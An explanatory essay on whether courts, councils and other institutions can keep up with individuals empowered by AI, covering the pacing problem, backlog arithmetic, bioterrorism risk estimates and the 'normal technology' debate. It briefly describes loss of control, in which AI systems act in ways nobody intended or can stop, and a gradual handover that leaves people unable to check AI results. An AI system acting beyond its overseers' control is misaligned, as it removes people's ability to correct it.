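# Whether Institutions Can Keep Pace with Individuals Empowered by Advanced AI

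## What it means for institutions to keep pace with individuals

Advanced AI creates empowered individuals, people or small groups who can do what used to need a team, a company or a state. Institutions are lasting sets of rules and roles that organise what people do together, such as courts, agencies, legislatures, universities, security services and markets. The question is whether institutions can adjust their rules, staff and tools in time, and whether they can do so in a way that leaves people with more power, not less.

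Suppose a resident wants to stop a building project next door. In one afternoon, the resident can use AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, to prepare a long objection full of legal references, a request for the council's records, and a complaint to send if the objection fails. Council officers must then check the references, consult colleagues and write a reply that would survive an appeal, which may take months. British public bodies already report something similar. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, from November 2026, describes complaints that have grown in number and length while the workers who answer them have no extra budget. Holly Wickens, a Labour caseworker, told The Guardian that AI is involved in half of the emails the office receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the newspaper's report.

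The resident's power is the power to make claims: to file, object, sue or apply, and so oblige somebody to respond. AI also adds to the power to produce. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, cites teams of a few people with hundreds of millions in revenue and predicts billion-dollar companies run by one person. For institutions, this often means more things to approve. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and Amodei expects AI to overload it. AI can also add to the power to destroy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Average delay is a fair measure of how an office copes with claims, because claims answered slowly are still answered. Averages are a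 poor measure of how well an institution copes with attacks, because one that succeeds can matter more than a thousand that fail.

How institutions adapt matters as well as how fast. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, borrow an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population, and the shortage of labour pushed wages up. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to cap workers' pay, and serfdom grew stronger there. Western lords did not, and feudalism weakened. The eastern lords also adapted to the shortage, but in a way that left most people with less power.

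### The pacing problem and its history

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The worry dates back to at least 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn wrote of a "cultural lag", the delay between a change in a society's tools and factories and the matching change in its laws and customs. According to the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, his theory holds that in modern times the first inventions are quite often technological, and institutions then have to adjust.

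Ogburn's main test case was the industrial accident. Under the common law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's carelessness. Few accidents happened on farms and in workshops, so the old law did little harm there. Ogburn judged that by sometime between 1850 and 1870, factories and railways were injuring enough people that automatic compensation was needed. American states adopted it around 1915, about half a century late. He estimated that there were 300,000 fatal accidents among men in industrial jobs between 1870 and 1910, by applying a later death rate to the workforce of the time.

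Ignorance does not explain why American states were slow to adopt workers' compensation, since Germany had a scheme in 1884. Ogburn's causes of lag include state legislatures that met only every second year, and remedies that one class needs but the whole society has to enact. Most of the lag came before the first statutes, and adoption was quick after that. Five states had compensation laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by the end of 1921.

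The theory's weak point is that somebody has to decide when the law ought to have changed, and Ogburn admitted that this date is hard to determine. Critics attacked the concept of *cultural lag* as subjective. According to the thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it survived partly because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. The charge of subjectivity also applies to anyone who calls today's AI law late. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that acts in the physical world through machines, tries to answer it with a measurable definition. The lag runs from a measurable change in deployment to a response able to address the consequences, and a public statement or an early consultation does not end it. It includes delays in noticing the change, in having institutions that fit it, and in getting help to those who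 lose by it.

Acting earlier doesn't easily solve the problem, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early on, a society can still control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. One reason control becomes harder is political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, groups form around a technology and come to have an interest in its continuing.

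Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which proposed ways to live with it. Without needing a forecast, a society can keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and favour many small units over a few large ones that are expensive to replace.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, applied the argument to law. He saw legislation in gridlock and regulation growing more rigid while technology sped up, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others with no oversight. The university's "Pacing Project" led to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In its opening essay, Andrew Askland argues that this gap matters because judges and regulators cannot apply principles well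 to facts they misunderstand.

Some current AI rules require developers to manage risks only if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this threshold may miss models it was meant to cover, because developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing power while it works on an answer. Old rules also settle new questions by default. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific law covered only copyright infringement.

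Scholars disagree about how serious the pacing problem is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislation and regulation may be structurally unable to catch up. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also regards the problem as enduring, but points out that law can change its own procedures, such as rules of evidence or an agency's authority to make rules. Marchant's remedy is soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that courts do not enforce directly. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he notes that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after he heard people insist that only such a law would suffice. His evidence for soft law is mixed. Of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he and a colleague collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

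The structural claim looks too strong as a general rule, because workers' compensation spread quickly once it started. But even a five-year lag would matter far more with a technology that improves from month to month.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

An institution can fall behind because its rules are out of date, but even one with good rules can fall behind if cases arrive faster than its staff can close them. If *a* cases arrive each month and the staff can close *s*, the backlog grows by *a* − *s* a month whenever *a* is greater than *s*. For example, if 120 cases arrive each month and the staff can close 110, the backlog grows by 10 cases a month, or 120 a year.

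Delays grow sharply well before arrivals reach capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one desk takes them in order. The time each case needs also varies at random, with many short cases and a few very long ones. As long as *a* stays below *s*, the average time from arrival to decision settles at 1/(*s* − *a*). With a capacity of 110 cases a month and 100 arrivals, that is a tenth of a month, or about three days. With 109 arrivals, 9 per cent more, the average is a whole month, ten times as long.

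| Arrivals per month (capacity 110) | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 month | 10 |
| 105 | 0.2 month | 21 |
| 108 | 0.5 month | 54 |
| 109 | 1 month | 109 |
| 109.9 | 10 months | 1,099 |

Cases arrive in bunches, so an institution needs spare capacity to clear the backlogs they create. An office that can handle ten more cases a month than it usually receives recovers quickly from a bad week, while an office that can handle only one more is still working through the backlog when the next bad week comes.

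AI can affect both *a* and *s*. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports a growing wave of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport City Council in Wales. The added volume raises *a*, and the added complexity lowers *s* because staff close fewer cases when each takes longer to read. If every case takes ten per cent more work, a monthly capacity of 110 cases falls to 100. The backlog at an office with 100 arrivals a month then never settles at a stable average, even if the number of people writing to it stays the same.

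The formula also works in the institution's favour. With 109 arrivals, raising capacity by eight per cent, from 110 to 119, brings the average back to a tenth of a month. But courts may not be able to make such gains as fast as the people who file cases can. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal civil cases, calls this problem "asymmetric adaptation". A litigant can start using a chatbot immediately, while a court must first consider procurement, ethics standards and reliability.

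An institution can also reduce the number of submissions it receives. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred attorney from filing for himself in his case, after he allegedly "flooded" a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. This protects everyone else waiting on the court but limits one person's ability to make claims. A general ban on AI for people without lawyers would limit that ability much more widely, and *The New Pro Se* advises against it, partly because AI may help some of them win remedies they could not otherwise pursue.

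Unlike the office in the model, real offices have several desks and take urgent cases first, and some people give up when the wait is long. Even with most of these complications, waits still climb steeply near full capacity, so a modest increase in claims can cause much longer waits at an office that was already busy.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

Delay is a mild harm compared with misuse and loss of control, which dominate debates about advanced AI. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. Loss of control is harm from AI systems acting in ways that nobody responsible for them intended or can stop. It can happen gradually, without a dramatic escape. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies, ministries and armies, none of them intending harm, each hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no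 longer check the results without the help of more AI.

Concentration of power means that a state, a company or a small group becomes able to act without the consent of others. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army that follows unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. The categories overlap, since a ruler who uses such an army against citizens is also misusing AI, but it is useful to separate them because a measure against one can worsen another. For example, monitoring everyone's use of AI might catch a terrorist, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever does the monitoring.

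Adaptation means changes in society that reduce harm from AI abilities that already exist and are spreading. Bernardi and colleagues contrast it with controls on the AI itself, which they expect to weaken as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by when it acts. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make names and addresses harder to find so that fewer emails arrive, train staff to recognise the ones that do, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less of value. Resilience is the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm that nobody prevented, though Bernardi and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a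 society's capacity to adapt.

### AI in December 2026, and four views of what follows

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and Amodei describes similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and their makers cannot withdraw, are some months behind the best models. More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026), though many people must appear in both counts.

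Writers hold four competing views on what individuals empowered by advanced AI mean for institutions. Some think a few malicious individuals could do harm that no institution can stop. Others think institutions can keep up, mainly because new abilities spread slowly through workplaces and daily life. A third group expects individuals' power to be temporary, because it will shift to the states and companies that control the most capable systems. A fourth group sees the main danger in people's moral and social limits, specifically what they choose to do with new abilities and how badly they cooperate.

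People who hold these views disagree on several questions of fact: how much AI adds to what one person could already do, whether defenders repair software faster than attackers break it, whether courts, agencies and universities can absorb the claims they now receive, and how quickly legislatures act once a harm is clear. They also disagree about whether adaptation empowers people or controls them, and whether deliberate human misuse or loss of control over AI is the greater danger.

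## The view that a few malicious individuals could do harm no institution can stop

Those who hold the most pessimistic of the four views accept that nearly everyone will use AI for ordinary purposes. They worry about the few who would like to kill on a huge scale and have so far lacked the means. If one of those few could kill millions, stopping 99 attackers out of 100 would not be enough.

### Joy's extreme individuals

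The argument took its modern shape in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired magazine essay by Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with the then-emerging technologies of genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). A nuclear weapon needed rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies, and that their products could copy themselves, so a single release might do enormous damage. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

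Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Kaczynski reminded him of *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote.

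Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years scientists would make the breakthrough needed for molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product, but by 2020 they had not. But his point about who can do harm doesn't depend on nanotechnology. He suggested the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, as a model for a response. According to PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*, he complained that even those had started roughly 15 years too late.

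### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He defines a black ball as a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The government could ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would rediscover the secret. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere. Many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb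 needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everybody opposes.
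- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom identifies four types of vulnerability.

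| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive force | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions |
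| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into another form of matter |

Of Bostrom's types of vulnerability, only Type 1 is about malicious individuals. Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could spend that year producing a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

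Bostrom considers four remedies. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely harmful, although he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work. He thinks changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because if a technology lets one person destroy everything, a single remaining member of the residual is enough to do it.

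That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's example of preventive policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. Global governance would also be necessary, because a worldwide plague could start in a single country that refused to police its citizens. Bostrom does not think governments could safely wait for proof of the danger, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

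Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he leaves the full case against such surveillance, including its use by despots, for others to weigh. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. Its wording is "at some point", with no date, so decades without a disaster hardly count against it. The missing date also makes it a weak basis for forecasting when a black ball will turn up, though it is still a reason to look for them early.

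### Amodei's steps from motive to ability

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, quotes Joy's warning in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and applies it to a specific kind of AI, one that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought such systems might be one to two years away, or considerably further. In this part of the essay, he assumes that the AI does what its users want, so he does not consider loss of control.

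He first claims that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably can't release a plague.

Amodei next claims that the same person rarely has both the motive and the ability. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious disease, which Amodei says was beyond even their abilities.

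Amodei expects AI to supply the missing ability by guiding an untrained person through a long process and helping whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support helps people who do not understand their computers. This would give a loner who wants to do harm the skill of an expert, who would almost never share that motive. Amodei worries most about biology because an attack could kill so many people and would be so hard to defend against.

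The middle step is less secure than the other two. Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This doesn't refute his argument, since a degree in engineering or law doesn't provide expertise in virology, but it suggests that education and a stable career are weaker protection than he implies.

### How the numbers work

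The chance that someone attempts a catastrophic attack depends heavily on how many people are able to attempt one. Let *N* be that number and *p* the chance that each of them tries in a given year. The average number of attempts a year is *N* × *p*. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 1 − e^(−*Np*). This calculation is illustrative, and nobody has measured *N* or *p*.

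Suppose 30,000 people are able to do such harm, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. Somebody would then try in about 3 per cent of years, and the chance of at least one attempt over 30 years would be about 60 per cent. Now suppose AI raises the number of able people to 100 million. If people become no more malicious, so that each person's chance of trying stays the same, about 100 would try every year.

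An attempt may fail to cause a catastrophe, so the next table also includes the chance that it succeeds. That chance depends on the attacker's skill and luck and on society's defences.

| Able people | Yearly chance that each tries | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt works | Successful attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 1 in 2 | One in 67 years |
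| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 2 | One a week |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 100 | One a year |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | One in 100 years |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1 in 100 | One in 100 years |

With the same 100 million able people, the result ranges from one disaster a week to one a century. To offset the growth in numbers and cut 100 attempts a year back to the original 0.03, defences would have to stop 99.97 per cent of them. This is why Bostrom asks for policing of "extremely high reliability", a standard that no police force meets for any crime.

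The result also depends on whether people with the ability to attack are less likely to want to. If the 30,000 experts are ten times less inclined to attack than other people, an attempt would occur in only about 0.3 per cent of years. Their good record would then be a poor guide to what happens once everyone else has their skills, as Amodei fears.

Righetti (2025), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the opposite assumption in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper puts the yearly chance of attempting an attack at about 0.3 in a million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and a tenth of that for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Experts are more aware that the option exists and more likely to think they would succeed. Ivins, for example, worked with anthrax professionally. Spreading the ability to novices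 then adds less risk per person, but there are many more of them. The model has about 150,000 of these biologists and 20 million of these graduates, so if all of them were able, the graduates would still make about 13 times as many attempts.

Righetti also estimates that there is currently a 0.15 per cent chance each year, or about one in 670, that a lone attacker or a group of up to five will deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti then supposes that AI helps attackers plan and enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and that no new safeguards are introduced. The number of people able to do the laboratory work rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance rises to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed these estimates,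 and their own median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1 per cent for the present and 0.6 per cent with AI.

These figures are far below 100 attempts a year, mainly because Righetti assumes that fewer people are capable and that each is much less likely to try. They are still high for an event that could kill millions. The estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent a year for the AI scenario. Righetti expects the rate at which people try to be the hardest part to estimate, since so few ever have.

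Both calculations assume that society stays the same while the number of people capable of an attack grows. After a first serious attack, copycats might make others more likely, but governments would also clamp down. The figure of a hundred attempts a year is therefore an estimate of the pressure institutions would face if they did nothing new, not a prediction of a typical year.

### Why such attacks have been so rare

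Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. Many want attention for a cause, which they can get far more easily with bombs or assassinations. An epidemic could also kill the attackers' own supporters, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti notes that lone attackers may care less about this risk because they have fewer allies to lose, and a few ideologies, such as those of some doomsday cults, might favour mass death.

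The historical record is an unreliable guide to how many people have such intentions. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend such an attack is above ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Yet Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, despite showing the world what a pandemic can do.

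Another barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work, often beside someone who has mastered it. Even with supervision, new students can need months to carry out a procedure. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply about how much this matters. Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. Many of the cases behind the sceptical view date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since. AI systems also do well on questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to outsiders, and Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested a possible doubling or tripling of the chance of success in several relevant areas. Answering questions is still easier than doing the laboratory work, so tacit knowledge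 is probably still a real obstacle, though a smaller one than it was.

Aum Shinrikyo is the sceptics' strongest example. The cult had skilled members and an estimated fortune of $500 million to $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, of which it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its attempts at biological attack failed. Even its most notorious success, the sarin attack, killed 14 people, far fewer than would die in the catastrophes that Bostrom and Amodei describe. If an organisation with so much money largely failed, a lone individual with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

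The reply is that Aum lacked know-how more than money, and AI offers know-how. The cult was also working with the biology of the early 1990s, and some experts in Righetti's report think it might have pursued viruses if modern methods had been available. Both points are reasonable, but they support the view only if advice can replace practice in the laboratory. A loner has one advantage over a cult, which is secrecy. In a study of American terrorists that Righetti cites, individuals went an average of 1,900 days from their first preparations to arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. It is unclear how much the individuals did in that time.

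Would-be attackers may lack patience more often than skill. Amodei calls the gap between what models could do and what bad actors attempt the "best objection" to his argument, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of work, which most disturbed people may not have the patience to finish. Forecasts that Righetti collected support this point about patience: people who would keep going for at least six months accounted for about 85 per cent of science graduates' total chance of success. AI would therefore have to shorten the work a great deal to help the impatient majority.

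Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. As biology advances, it may also become possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive. A motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up across millions of people and a few years.

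This answer makes a convincing case that some people would attempt such harm, but a weaker case that they would succeed. Aum had the motive and tried, but failed. A rare motive is enough for catastrophe only if an attempt has a good chance of working, so Amodei's case depends on AI raising that chance for people who are neither skilled nor especially persistent.

AI might also affect motive, which the calculations treat as fixed. Several specialists in threat assessment, the work of spotting people who may turn violent, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning. One said that getting technical information from a chatbot gives such people "a feeling of power". The specialists were drawing on cases, which don't show how often this happens, and OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. If the specialists are right, AI could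 increase the number of people who try to do harm as well as the number who are able to.

### What could still stop an attacker

Bostrom and Amodei both think disaster can be avoided. Bostrom says that even a vulnerable world could be made stable, and Amodei calls humanity's odds "good" if it acts decisively and carefully. Attackers also make mistakes. Righetti reviews research which found that between 21 and 76 per cent of lone terrorists gave away something about their plans or intentions beforehand, depending on the study and on what counts as a leak. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 cases, and such databases probably miss many failures.

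Amodei wants several layers of defence. AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate programs that detect and block harmful answers. Governments can require companies to disclose risks, then pass narrower laws as the evidence improves. He also supports legally requiring firms that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying, which American federal law did not do when he wrote. Better disease monitoring, air purification and faster vaccines would limit the damage from an attack that these measures failed to prevent.

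Amodei is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than biological attacks, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill and defenders may be able to keep up with them. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise a response across whole populations very quickly. For biology he would therefore rely mainly on prevention, much of which now rests with private companies. Anthropic's blocking programs account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. When Amodei wrote, no rule required companies to keep such programs, so a competitor could save money by dropping them. The programs also offer no protection once somebody downloads a capable open-weight model and runs it without them.

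## The view that institutions can keep up

People who think institutions can keep up mostly accept that AI companies' safeguards will not stop every attacker, and look for protection outside the model. Some argue that AI will change society slowly because people and organisations change slowly. Others argue, independently of that claim, that a society is safer when many people have AI and defenders use it well than when a few companies or governments control it.

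### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change society slowly. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Both transformed societies, but people stayed in charge of them and had years to adjust.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people often run together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide to use them. Much later, organisations, customs and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title use programming as an example. The language model comes first, then a code editor that uses one, then individuals who build simple apps for themselves, and finally "extreme personalization". A laboratory breakthrough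 can suddenly speed up the first stage without speeding up the others.

Products take time to develop because a system that passes its tests can still fail in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors had already noticed. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because learning on real roads puts people at risk.

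Organisations take even longer to adapt. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

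They expect change to be slowest where mistakes can kill people or destroy their livelihoods. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Regulation requires some of this caution, and regulators can require more after a scare. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading.

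Slow diffusion gives institutions extra time, but that time helps only if they learn from it, and they are less likely to do so when harm is hard to trace. They did learn with self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators acted slowly on social media, partly because researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, whereas a car crash has an obvious cause.

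The argument does not require AI models to be weak. By September 2025, some readers had become more sympathetic to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might have misunderstood the argument.

### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build a model that people cannot misuse. Each step of a fraud can look innocent, so a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user is a marketer or a thief. They would put the main defences where an attack arrives, in email filters, web browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen people who try to buy dangerous materials and equipment.

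They also oppose "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models. They argue that enforcement would have to become harsher over time, because many organisations already know how to train capable models and the cost keeps falling. If enforcement succeeded, thousands of products might rely on one company's model, and a single flaw could expose them all, much as worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

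Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose building resilience before harm happens. Governments would hire more technical experts, set up early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. These measures would help however AI develops. They also want to promote competition and open models, but concede this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend this approach "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

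The advice on biology works only as well as the defences it relies on, and Amodei noted that in January 2026 American federal law did not require screening of DNA orders. A government that declines to control models and does not require screening has neither protection. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that much of it is secret and needs separate analysis, so it has a large gap for anyone asking about security services.

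### Fast individuals and slow institutions

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, replies that AI should be compared to smartphones, search engines and social media, which became widely used within years, rather than to electricity. A factory had to install motors and rearrange its floor to benefit from electricity, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. The essay also objects that the 2024 survey left out businesses that build AI into their own software, and probably missed the heaviest users.

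AI has since spread to more than a billion users, a pace that favours this reply. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering modest, but it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Software may be a poor guide to how AI will spread in hospitals or courts, though, because programmers build the tools they use and can often test the results within minutes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* itself says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

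The harder problem for institutions is that people adopt AI at very different speeds. Most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to organisations, so they hardly slow down a resident who writes to the council with a chatbot, but they do slow down the council's reply. If individuals change in one year and institutions in ten, slow diffusion contributes to the gap between them.

Attackers are the extreme case. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an operator whose AI turns publicly known software flaws into attacks on tens of thousands of targets over lunch. The operator needs neither committee approval nor a budget for the next financial year. Ellis contrasts this with an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated other software on it. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg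 et al., 2026), a strategy paper by Estonian officials and experts, reports that the delay between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders have AI too, and can search their own systems before attackers do. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. This is an advantage, but finding a flaw doesn't protect the airport until somebody replaces the computer, and the slowness that gives institutions time to respond also delays their defences.

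But institutions can survive without matching attackers' speed. Estonia has faced cyberattacks from a far larger adversary since 2007. Raieste and colleagues accept that some attacks will succeed, and want to make them "nondecisive" by choosing in advance which public services must never fail. But they also want defenders to work at machine speed, within the law.

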